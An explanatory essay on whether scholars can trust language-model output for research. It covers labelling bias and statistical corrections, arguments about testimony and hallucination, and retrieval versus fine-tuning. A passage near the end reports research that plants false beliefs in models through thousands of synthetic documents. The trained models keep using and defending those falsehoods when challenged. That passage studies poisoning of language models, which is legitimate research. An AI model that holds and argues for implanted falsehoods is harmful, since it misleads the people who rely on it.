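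Thomas and colleagues tested the idea with 11 set-ups on 20 models. Besides the peer reviews, they used 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and asked the model which day was lower in calories. The second day was lower about half the time, so a researcher who wanted to show that people had eaten less on the second day needed a false result. They counted an attempt as successful if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time, or labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. When a set-up succeeded on one model, it failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In the preregistered part of the study, it failed in six of seven cases.

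The diary figures probably overstate the danger. Tossing a coin for each pair would reach 53% about three times in ten, and only two of the 184 valid results reached 59%, the level an ordinary significance test on 100 pairs requires. Overall, 24% of the results passed the 53% mark. Set-ups that had passed it on one model did so on the next 27% of the time, so an earlier success barely helped predict a later one. The method works because of that unpredictability, but it also suggests that many of the original successes were luck.

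The method makes it harder to choose a prompt because of the results it produces, but it doesn't make the labels accurate. If all current models share a bias, as they did with the tweets, the next model may well have it too.

### Correcting the results with hand-labelled texts

To deal with a shared bias, scholars need some labels from people. The usual approach is to have experts label a random sample of the texts and use the differences between their labels and the model's to correct the whole analysis. One widely used version is design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues developed. For each text in the sample, it replaces the model's label with

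corrected value = model's label + (human label − model's label) / π

Here π is the probability that a text entered the sample. If experts label one text in ten, π is 0.1, and each correction counts ten times because it represents ten texts. Texts outside the sample keep the model's label.

Suppose a model labels 30% of one party's tweets as uncivil and 22% of the other's. Experts then label a sample of the tweets and find that the model overstated the first rate by 12 percentage points and the second by 2. The corrected rates are 18% and 20%, so the first party is now the more civil one. The sample has to be random, because if the experts choose texts that are easy to label, the model's errors on those texts won't represent its errors on the rest.

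On the legislators' tweets, all the corrected estimates came within about 0.02 of the result from the human labels, even for a set-up that had mislabelled 48% of the tweets. But they were imprecise. When experts labelled 10% of the tweets, the 95% confidence interval from those labels alone was 0.25 wide. With the correction, it was 0.30 wide for the best prompted set-up and 0.46 for the worst. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera then combined the labels of three open models, giving more weight to those that best predicted the human labels. This brought the interval back to about the width obtained without any model, so in this case the researcher would have done just as well to analyse only the hand-labelled tweets.

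Baumann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion across their 37 tasks. When they used 100 hand-labelled texts and no model, about 10% of the tests produced a false positive, compared with 30% or more when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Correcting the mixed labels also reduced false positives, but it could raise the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 hand-labelled texts, using those alone gave the lowest overall risk, at about 20%.

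A model adds precision only if its errors vary less than what the scholar is measuring. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that researchers can check this on the hand-labelled sample before they pay to label the full corpus. For the five thousand case reports, the historian could label 500 at random, test the prompt on them, and calculate whether having the model label the other 4,500 would make the estimate more precise.

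All these corrections assume that the human label is right, which is doubtful for texts on which careful readers disagree. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead. If 500 of the 5,000 case reports are ambiguous and the model labels 1,800 of the others as favouring contagion, the share that favours it is between 36%, if none of the ambiguous reports do, and 46%, if they all do. To find ambiguous reports in a large corpus, they use disagreement between models as a guide and have people check a random sample.

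## The case against resting claims on any of the three

Scholars who check a model's output against hand-labelled samples, held-out texts or linked sources assume that it could support a scholarly claim if it passed enough checks. Some sceptics object to relying on the output at all, whether the scholar used retrieval, fine-tuning or prompting, so a better search or a cleaner training set would not satisfy them.

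### Nobody answers for the output

A historian who cites a colleague for the date of a letter relies on testimony. The colleague has vouched for the date, and anyone who doubts it can ask how she arrived at it. If it is wrong, she can retract it, with some damage to her reputation. Philosophers disagree about why testimony justifies belief, but on many accounts it matters that a speaker intends to inform and takes responsibility for what she says. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) cites several philosophers who hold that AI systems lack the kind of justified beliefs and communicative intentions that humans have, but treats the question as unresolved.

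*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A person who gave these answers would have to explain them. There is nobody to ask for an explanation of the model's answers, and a fourth attempt might only produce another date.

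So a scholar can't cite a model as an authority as she would cite a colleague, but someone else can still answer for what it produced. In *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, Jing (2026) asks whether any person or institution can give reasons for a judgement, respond to counterexamples and withdraw it if necessary, setting aside whether machines can be responsible. A historian who checks the letter's date and prints it under her own name meets this standard, and would also meet Mirończuk's requirement of authorial warrant. But this concedes the sceptics' point, because the claim now rests on her check and the model has supplied only a suggestion.

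### Instruments instead of witnesses

Defenders can reply that testimony is the wrong comparison. A thermometer has no beliefs and takes no responsibility, but scientists rely on it because someone has tested it against known temperatures. Few historians who date a manuscript by radiocarbon could reproduce the laboratory's calculations. Ordinary publication also involves less checking than the ideal of testimony suggests. *In the room but not on the byline*, a commentary on AI in addiction science, points out that reviewers rarely re-run analyses and that editors cannot audit the raw data behind every submission.

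If a model is an instrument, it should be judged by its reliability. This approach works well for labelling the five thousand case reports on contagion, where the task is well defined and a hand-labelled sample gives the error rate. It works less well for open questions. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of 500 test questions about Victorian novelists. If most of the questions were about Dickens and George Eliot, a scholar can infer little from that figure about the model's accuracy on someone who published a single novel in 1871.

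A thermometer that is accurate at 20 and 30 degrees will almost certainly be accurate at 25. Language models are less predictable, as Camuffo and colleagues found when they rearranged the clauses of a prompt. The comparison with instruments therefore justifies relying on a model only for tasks close to those it has been tested on.

### Choices the scholar did not make

A second objection concerns control over inquiry. *Beyond Tools* (Chen, 2025) discusses epistemic agency, people's capacity to control how they form and revise their beliefs. It involves taking an active part in inquiry, accepting responsibility for the result and following a community's standards of evidence. The paper is about schools, and it concludes that two AI systems widely used by teachers gave too little support to teachers' skilled judgement and might encourage bad habits. The same worry applies to the AI summaries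 above search results, which spare readers the work of gathering sources, judging their credibility and forming an interpretation.

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann extend the argument to historians, who could lose control over which sources to use, what counts as relevant and how to frame the evidence. They expect that unless historians design their own tools, commercial vendors will design ones that hide these decisions for convenience. Simons and colleagues similarly note that chat interfaces make models easier to use but conceal the models' assumptions about meaning and similarity. A historian can ask a chatbot why it left out a source, but the reply is newly generated text and may not describe what happened during the search.

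Historians have never made all these choices themselves, though. Archivists decide which papers to keep, cataloguers choose the subject headings, and the editor of a politician's correspondence decides which letters to print. Chen accepts that people must rely on others for some of their knowledge, as with weather forecasts. Hardly anyone could check the measurements and models behind a forecast, but the people who run the system are committed to accuracy. Chen contrasts this with social media platforms, whose algorithms select material to hold users' attention.

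Another advantage of forecasts is that the next day's weather shows whether they were right. A ranking of letters by relevance can't be tested this way, and nor can an editor's selection, but a good editor explains the principles behind the selection in a preface, and reviewers can argue with them.

Scholars can do something similar with a model by publishing the selection criteria, saving the model's scores and reasons, and reading a random sample of what it rejected. If a historian would have kept 4 of 200 sampled letters, the 10,000 rejected letters probably include about 200 worth keeping.

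Framing is harder to test than selection. If a system presents a set of letters as evidence of hopes and fears about automation, a historian who first sees them presented that way may never consider that they are mainly about wages. The objection is therefore more serious for framing.

### Illusions of understanding

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) examines what happens to researchers who trust AI, even when its output is correct. It divides scientists' hopes for AI into four roles. An Oracle digests the literature, a Surrogate stands in for research subjects, a Quant analyses data too large or complex for people, and an Arbiter judges papers and proposals. The first three correspond closely to using a model's output as a report, a simulation or a measurement.

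They warn of three illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, researchers think they understand something better than they do, perhaps because a model predicts it with 97% accuracy. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, they think they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those AI tools can test. In the illusion of objectivity, they believe a tool has no standpoint, or represents every standpoint, when it reflects its training data and developers.

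The first illusion has the most direct evidence. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge, as did students who answered test questions with AI assistance. The other two illusions are predictions about whole fields. Messeri and Crockett compare these fields to single-crop farms, which are efficient but vulnerable to disease. They don't expect better models to help, since more convincing tools may attract more uncritical trust.

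Later research gives some support to the prediction of narrowing. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics studied and a 22% fall in engagement between scientists. Although this is some of the best evidence for the sceptics, it depended on a language model to identify the papers that used AI. Hao and colleagues treated the model as an instrument and tested it against experts' labels, where it scored 0.875 on a measure that combines missed papers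 and false alarms.

Narrowing isn't inevitable, however. Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026) studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. AlphaFold made neglected proteins easier to study, and a model might do the same for unread archives by making them searchable.

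Incomplete understanding is also normal in research. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin and colleagues describe it at every stage from designing an experiment to answering reviewers. A historian who cites a specialist's book on Prussian tariffs may understand the tariffs less well than the footnote suggests. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, a commentary on their paper, accepts that such gaps are normal but argues that letting a model do one's thinking adds illusions that researchers could avoid.

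This limits what the author can claim to understand, but it does not show that a claim produced with a model is false or badly supported. Messeri and Crockett allow that the risk may be low when researchers use AI within their own expertise, for instance to write code they could have written themselves with more time.

### A proof that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a mathematical case against relying on language models. It treats a model as a computable function, a procedure that takes any string of text and always finishes with an output. A second function, f, gives the one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates if, however much training it receives, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

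Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor developed in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of all the models in some family, in every state of training, labelled h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. A second list contains every possible input, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The table shows how the two lists might begin, with invented numbers as outputs.

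| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| h₁ | 2 | **7** | 5 |
| h₂ | 4 | 0 | **5** |
| f | 5 | 8 | 6 |

We construct f by changing each number on the diagonal, here by adding 1. Model h₀ is then wrong about s₀, because it outputs 4 and the correct answer is 5. Similarly, h₁ is wrong about s₁, h₂ is wrong about s₂, and so on down the list. Every model in the family is on the list, so none matches f everywhere.

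A second version makes f(s₁) differ from the outputs of both h₀ and h₁, f(s₂) differ from those of h₀, h₁ and h₂, and so on. Each model is then wrong about infinitely many inputs. The family can include every model that runs within a broad limit on computing time, and Xu and colleagues say that all current models do.

The proof is valid, but the correct answer to s₁ is 8 only because h₁ output 7. The function f need not describe anything a person would want to know. The same method could produce a function that a pocket calculator gets wrong. The theorem rules out a model that is right about every computable function, but it doesn't imply that any model must be wrong about who wrote *The Origin of Species*.

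A model can make infinitely many errors and still rarely be wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from the infinite number of errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", but this doesn't follow, as Suzuki, He and colleagues explain in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but the chance of being asked one of them is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

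Suzuki and colleagues also prove that enough correct training data can bring the probability of error arbitrarily close to zero, even for the f in the table. Their proof uses a program that memorises answers, which can require an enormous amount of data. Neither this result nor the theorem they were responding to gives an error rate for a real model.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work offers little insight into probabilities and doesn't cover errors on problems a model can compute. Most of what a historian would ask falls into that category. They also think their theorem about individual models doesn't apply when a model receives outside knowledge, as in retrieval. This exemption may be narrower than it sounds, because a model combined with a fixed document collection is still a computable function, and one could construct a function f that it gets wrong.

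A model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is useless. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong. For a consistent theory of arithmetic rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorems, no program that always finishes can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, so it must decline to answer some of them to avoid errors. Imamura adds that this worst-case result doesn't estimate how often real systems hallucinate.

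### Error rates that researchers can estimate

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no further training. A database attached to a calculator could avoid hallucinating by answering a fixed set of questions and responding "I don't know" to everything else.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a minimum error rate for base models on arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. The rate is roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The derivation draws on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. When many items appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model can only guess at those. The result assumes that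 the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often it is right.

This should worry scholars more than the diagonal argument does. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but they are more likely to make mistakes about people who appear in only one obituary, and archival research is full of such people.

Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would then have an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model would do better to abstain and score 0.

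Abstaining also has a drawback. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that reports 75% confidence in every answer and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

In a simulation where the model separated correct from incorrect answers about as well as is typical in published results, they found that reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. For 1,000 questions, that is 390 of the 750 correct answers. They suggest that models should instead express uncertainty, so that the reader can treat a doubtful answer as a hypothesis, much like the *Zwischentexte* of Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann. Their figures are for models without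 search, but still show why a scholar can't use a good average score to decide which sentences to trust.

### Claims that carry their own check

Anyone who doubts that 8,051 is 83 times 97 can multiply the two numbers. It doesn't matter whether the factors came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess, because the check doesn't depend on trusting the source or knowing how accurate the method has been.

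Formal proof extends this to much harder claims. In 2012, after about six years of work, a team led by Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem. The theorem is an important step in the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite groups. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the whole classification in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The human proof of the classification runs to about 15,000 pages.

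A checking program tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. The person or program writing the proof may try many false steps, but the checker rejects them. Formal checking can also expose errors that human referees missed. A reader therefore has better grounds for accepting a machine-checked proof than for accepting experts' testimony, though people still have to make sure that the checker works and that the formal definitions mean what mathematicians intend.

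A proof checker can settle whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but most papers contain claims it can't test, such as whether a result is new or what an experiment means. AI wrote all but one section of *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a study of a method for training neural networks. In that section, its human authors say they inspected the theorem statements, proof dependencies, experimental logs and claims of novelty, and they ask readers to look for claims that "outrun their available verifier".

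A checked claim may also leave people without an explanation. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that an archive of correct AI findings that nobody can explain would not fulfil science's aim of understanding. A reader can accept this argument and still accept the findings as true.

Historians make claims of this kind too. Suppose a model points to a letter dated 1848 that contains a word ten years before the earliest example in any dictionary. A historian who opens the letter, finds the word and confirms the date has established the earlier use, and the argument no longer depends on the model. But opening the letter can't establish that nobody used the word before 1848, because that claim depends on how thoroughly the system searched.

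### When the check is the research

Jing describes a historical report in which every citation is genuine and every fact has passed verification. But its main causal judgement repeats a secondary work without considering the contrary evidence in the primary sources or explaining why the judgement applies to this case. Jing uses the term "standing substitution" for treating success on such limited checks as proof of the whole interpretation.

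People also write reports like this. But a finished historical argument has usually been some evidence that its author read the sources and struggled with the awkward ones, because it was hard to write one without doing so. A model can generate the text without that work. Jing therefore asks for someone to be responsible for the judgement, and for a public record that lets readers return to the materials, separate facts from inferences, and see what would lead to a revision or withdrawal. These requirements make mistakes easier to find, but Jing doesn't claim they make an interpretation true.

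If a historian returns to the sources, looks for evidence against a model's interpretation and still finds it convincing, she can defend it as her own. Where it came from no longer matters, just as it doesn't matter who found the factors of 8,051. But checking an interpretation saves less work than checking factors or labels. Multiplying two numbers takes seconds, however long it took to find them, and labelling a few hundred case reports by hand takes far less time than labelling five thousand. To check an interpretation of 65 readers' letters, she has to read the letters and whatever else might count against it.

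Scholars have the best case for relying on models when checking a result takes much less work than finding it. The sceptics' case is strongest when the two take about the same work, as with interpretation, because a scholar who has saved a great deal of time there has probably skipped the check.

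## Which method gets the facts right

Researchers can compare these methods by asking the same language model thousands of questions with known answers, with retrieval, with fine-tuning and with neither, and counting the correct responses. Retrieval has usually produced the most. Fine-tuning has done better in a few recent comparisons, but only when the training set contained questions close to those in the test, or at least a hundred times as much text as the original documents.

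### Retrieval against training on raw text

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, ran one of the first such comparisons. Their task, which they called knowledge injection, is to use a body of relevant text to raise a model's score on a set of factual questions. The score is the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. By their definition, a model has some knowledge of a subject if it does better than guessing, although they acknowledge that it may also do so by reasoning its way to a likely option.

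They compare retrieval to taking an exam with the textbook at hand, and fine-tuning to reading the textbook beforehand and taking the exam without it.

Ovadia and colleagues compared retrieval with fine-tuning on Llama 2, Mistral and Orca 2, each with about 7 billion weights. The text came from Wikipedia, and fine-tuning meant continued pretraining on the articles. One set of questions covered anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory, using facts that were probably already in the models' pretraining data. Each subject was tested with and without worked examples in the prompt, giving 30 comparisons across the three models. Retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of them, but often narrowly. On prehistory without examples, Mistral scored 71.3% with neither method, 71.9% after fine-tuning and 75.0% with retrieval.

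The gap was far larger on 910 questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended.

| Method | Mistral | Llama 2 | Orca 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the articles | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Fine-tuning with ten paraphrases of each passage | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
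| Retrieval and fine-tuning with paraphrases | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

Fine-tuning on the articles alone made Llama 2 perform worse. Adding paraphrases to the training set improved all three models' scores, and more paraphrases raised them further. Ovadia and colleagues suggest that a model has to see a new fact in many wordings to learn it, because it can memorise a sentence without being able to use its content. Later research has largely supported this.

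Retrieval had an advantage in this test, though. GPT-4 had written each question from a single passage in the collection, so the search only had to find that passage.

Lakatos, Pollner and colleagues (2024) also favour retrieval in *Investigating the performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and fine-tuning*, after tests on literature about maize growing, urban monitoring and COVID-19. Their evidence is weaker on questions of fact because they scored answers mainly by how closely the wording resembled a reference answer, and an answer can get the year wrong and still match every other word. Fine-tuning scored 8% higher on one of their four measures.

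### Questions that need more than one fact

Historical questions often require several pieces of information. To answer who was governor of the state where a ship brought down a bridge in March 2024, a model may need one article that describes the accident and another that names the governor. Researchers call these multi-hop questions, and they are harder for retrieval because the search has to find every piece and the model has to combine them.

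Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, compared the methods on two sets of multi-hop questions. One was an existing set of science questions with eight options each, which came with a collection of 17 million sentences. For the other, they gathered Wikipedia's descriptions of events in the United States in 2024 and had two language models write more than 10,000 questions from them, with four options each. All the models they tested were pretrained on data from before 2024.

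The comparison included both continued pretraining on the raw text and supervised training on questions with their answers. For retrieval, the software put the best four of 20 candidate passages into the context, along with three worked examples. The science scores in the table are averages over seven fields.

| Questions | Model | Original | Retrieval | Trained on raw text | Trained on questions and answers |
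|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 events | Mistral 7B | 28% | 65% | 32% | 81% |
| 2024 events | Llama 2 7B | 28% | 67% | 33% | 83% |
| 2024 events | Llama 2 7B Instruct | 33% | 75% | 39% | 88% |
| Science | Mistral 7B | 35% | 61% | 36% | 80% |
| Science | Llama 2 7B | 36% | 63% | 37% | 81% |
| Science | Llama 2 7B Instruct | 41% | 74% | 42% | 86% |

Training on raw text added 4 to 7 percentage points on the 2024 events and about one point on science. Retrieval more than doubled the scores on the events. Training on questions and answers did best, which looks like a strong result for fine-tuning.

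This result is of limited use to a scholar with an archive. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions about the 2024 events and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same short passages. The model had therefore trained on questions about the events in the test, and probably in some cases on the same facts. To get a similar result, a historian would need training questions about everything she might later want to ask. The supervised models also had a new output layer that could only choose between options, so they could not have answered an open question.

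The training may also have taught the models to recognise how correct options tend to look when a language model writes them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training can mix knowledge with such patterns. Testing the models on events that none of the training questions covered would help separate the two. Until then, the fairest comparison for someone who has only documents is between retrieval and training on raw text, and retrieval does much better.

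### Why new facts are hard to train in

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first sorted questions by whether PaLM 2, a Google model, could already answer them. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, sampled many answers, and classed the fact as unknown if the model never gave the right one. They then trained the model on question sets with different proportions of known and unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

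The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it adapted to the known ones. As it did learn them, it began to make mistakes on other questions. Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Accuracy is in per cent. K is the share of the whole training set made up of known examples that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown examples. Suppose half the training set is known and half unknown. If the model has learned 90% of the known half and 10% of the unknown half early in training, K is 0.45 and U is 0.05, which gives an accuracy of 39.8%. Once it has learned all the examples, K and U are both 0.5 and accuracy falls to 36.4%.

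Training only on facts the model didn't know did the most damage. On test questions that the original model had answered reliably, accuracy was 95.6% when training stopped at the best point and 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Stopping early avoids most of the harm, but by then the model has learned few of the new facts. Early stopping therefore suits a developer who wants to teach a style of answering, but not a historian who wants the model to learn what is in the archive.

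Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts they already knew before training. Accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

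New facts apparently cause errors by interfering with old ones that the model represents in a similar way, rather than by using up limited storage space. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model invented facts about places, some with realistic names and some with names like "Loc_fcfb42". After it learned that the made-up city "Bergadena" is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about the places with code-like names did almost no harm, even when there were a million of them. This is a problem for anyone training a model on an archive, because the people and places in it have ordinary names.

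They also found a remedy, called self-distillation. The software first trains the model briefly on known facts and saves a copy. It then trains on the full set with an extra penalty whenever the model's probabilities drift away from those of the copy:

total loss = loss on the training examples + penalty for drifting from the copy

This cut the fall in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. LoRA, the small-adapter method that most scholars would use, did not protect old facts nearly as well. So the 2024 finding still holds for ordinary fine-tuning, but the damage is now avoidable.

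Another result from Kaplan and colleagues may help explain the low scores for raw text in Yang and colleagues' comparison. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, the model learned how to answer the questions but picked up only 1% of the unknown facts. Yang and colleagues also trained only attention layers, using LoRA. The experiments differ in other ways, but training more of the weights might have let the model absorb more from the raw text. Kaplan and colleagues' result also makes it more likely that some of the success of Yang and colleagues' supervised models came from patterns in the options.

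### The reversal curse

Even when fine-tuning teaches a model a fact, the model may be able to use it in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each fact, all putting the name first. Given the name, the model produced the right description 50% of the time, but given the description, it never produced the right name. When the training sentences put the description first, the model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time.

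This happens because the model is trained to predict each token from the tokens before it. In the sentence about Barrington, her name comes before the film's title, so training makes the title more probable after her name without making her name more probable after the title.

Berglund and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in facts from pretraining. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79% of the celebrities they asked about. When they asked instead for the child of each parent, it gave the right name for only 33%, even though they asked about each parent ten times and accepted a single correct answer. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

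Entries in a biographical dictionary begin with a name, so a model trained on such a dictionary should be better at describing a named person than at identifying who translated a given pamphlet, which historians often need to do.

The problem persists in newer models. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (*The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, 2026) trained Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, in the ordinary way and found accuracy near zero on reversed facts. They then preceded each sentence with a copy that had some words blanked out, so the model sometimes had to predict the name from the rest. This raised accuracy to 45% on the invented celebrities, but accuracy stayed at zero if they never blanked out the name. Inside the model, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely related than unrelated facts, which suggests the model had stored two separate entries instead of one fact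 it could use both ways.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes the failure to word order in training and reports that training on both orders largely removes it. A model can therefore learn both that Barrington directed the film and that the film's director was Barrington, but its training data must include both sentences.

### Facts in the context are easier to use

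This does not affect facts in the model's context in the same way. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented information with putting the same documents in the prompt. On reversed questions about the celebrities, the fine-tuned model scored near zero, while the prompted model was almost always right.

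A similar gap appeared in simple logic. One document might state that all glon are yomp and that all troff are glon, which implies that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuned models drew such conclusions somewhat more often than chance, and prompted models drew them much more often. This is probably one reason retrieval does well. The model can reverse the statements in a retrieved passage and combine them with other passages, whereas after training it may be able to use the same information only in the form in which it appeared.

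Fine-tuned models could sometimes work out the reverse of a fact when it belonged to a larger set of related facts, presumably because other sentences supported the reversed version. Longer contexts could interfere with the model's performance, so for the largest collections Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the context.

To improve the training, they then had a model read the documents in its context, rephrase and reverse their sentences, and draw conclusions that connected them. Fine-tuning on the documents and this new material closed most of the gap with prompting, and on some questions the fine-tuned model did better than the prompted one.

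### Rewriting the corpus until training works

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) took the idea much further in *Synthetic Mixed Training*. Their main test used 265 stories, averaging about 6,000 tokens, and 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them. A model with 70 billion weights generated up to 700 million tokens of new text from the stories, about 400 times the length of the originals. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on this text.

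Existing ways of generating the training text stopped improving before the trained model matched retrieval, and the best remained 4.6% behind. Han and colleagues then trained the model on equal parts rewritten documents, which mainly taught it the facts, and questions with explained answers, which mainly taught it how to recall them. It answered 67.0% of the test questions correctly, compared with about 65.3% for retrieval. The score rose to about 68% when they asked the larger model to focus each rewritten document on a particular question.

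The test was repeated with medical records and financial reports, and with Qwen3 8B as well as Llama. The trained model beat retrieval in five of the six combinations of model and material. The average gain was 2.6% relative to retrieval's score, which is small for the computing that training takes. But it overturns the older conclusion that fine-tuning can't compete with retrieval on new facts.

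A second line of research tests whether a model can use what it has learned in this way. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models false claims, so that correct answers from pretraining could not be mistaken for successful training. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is about 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if the claim were true. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

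The researchers measured what they call "belief depth", the extent to which a model treats the new fact like one it learned in pretraining. Besides asking direct questions, they asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also told the model that someone had just trained it on something false, and had another model argue against the fact over four rounds of conversation. In most cases the trained model kept using the false fact and defending it. Giving a trained reasoning model more time to think made almost no difference.

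The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity used it in physics problems, but could still identify it as an error when asked to find the mistake in a text.

Training on many varied documents can teach a model a fact thoroughly enough that it can apply it in new situations, but the method works just as well on plausible falsehoods. If a historian generates thousands of training documents from a letter with a misread date, the model may learn the wrong date and argue for it. The same could happen if the model that rewrites the archive introduces an error.

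Training may also do wider harm. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained on synthetic documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

### When retrieval brings back the wrong passages

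Retrieval avoids the difficulties of training but depends on the search finding the right passage. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes retrieval as moving the reliability problem from the model to the search system, because a model given the wrong passage will still quote it accurately.

The most detailed evidence comes from medicine. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts assessed each stage of a conventional retrieval system. They judged only 21.8% of the top 16 passages relevant, or about three and a half per question. For 31% of the questions, no passage was relevant, so the remaining questions averaged about five relevant passages and eleven irrelevant ones.

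Answers that cited irrelevant passages tended to be less accurate, and those that lacked supporting evidence or failed to cite it tended to be less complete. Hard questions may partly explain these associations, since they could lead to both poor searches and poor answers. The researchers also built a version that targeted these weaknesses. Clinicians who did not know which system had produced each answer rated the new version's leading diagnoses as appropriate more often, but they assessed only 40 dermatology cases, so the difference may be due to chance.

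Specialist vocabulary is a common reason for poor searches. In *Golden-Retriever*, An, Ding and colleagues (2024) worked with documents from the data-storage company Western Digital. When someone asked about the "PUC architecture" of a memory chip, an ordinary retrieval system expanded the abbreviation as "Process-Unit-Controller" instead of the correct "Peripheral Under Cell". Such an error makes the system search for the wrong documents, and handling the results carefully can't supply the right ones.

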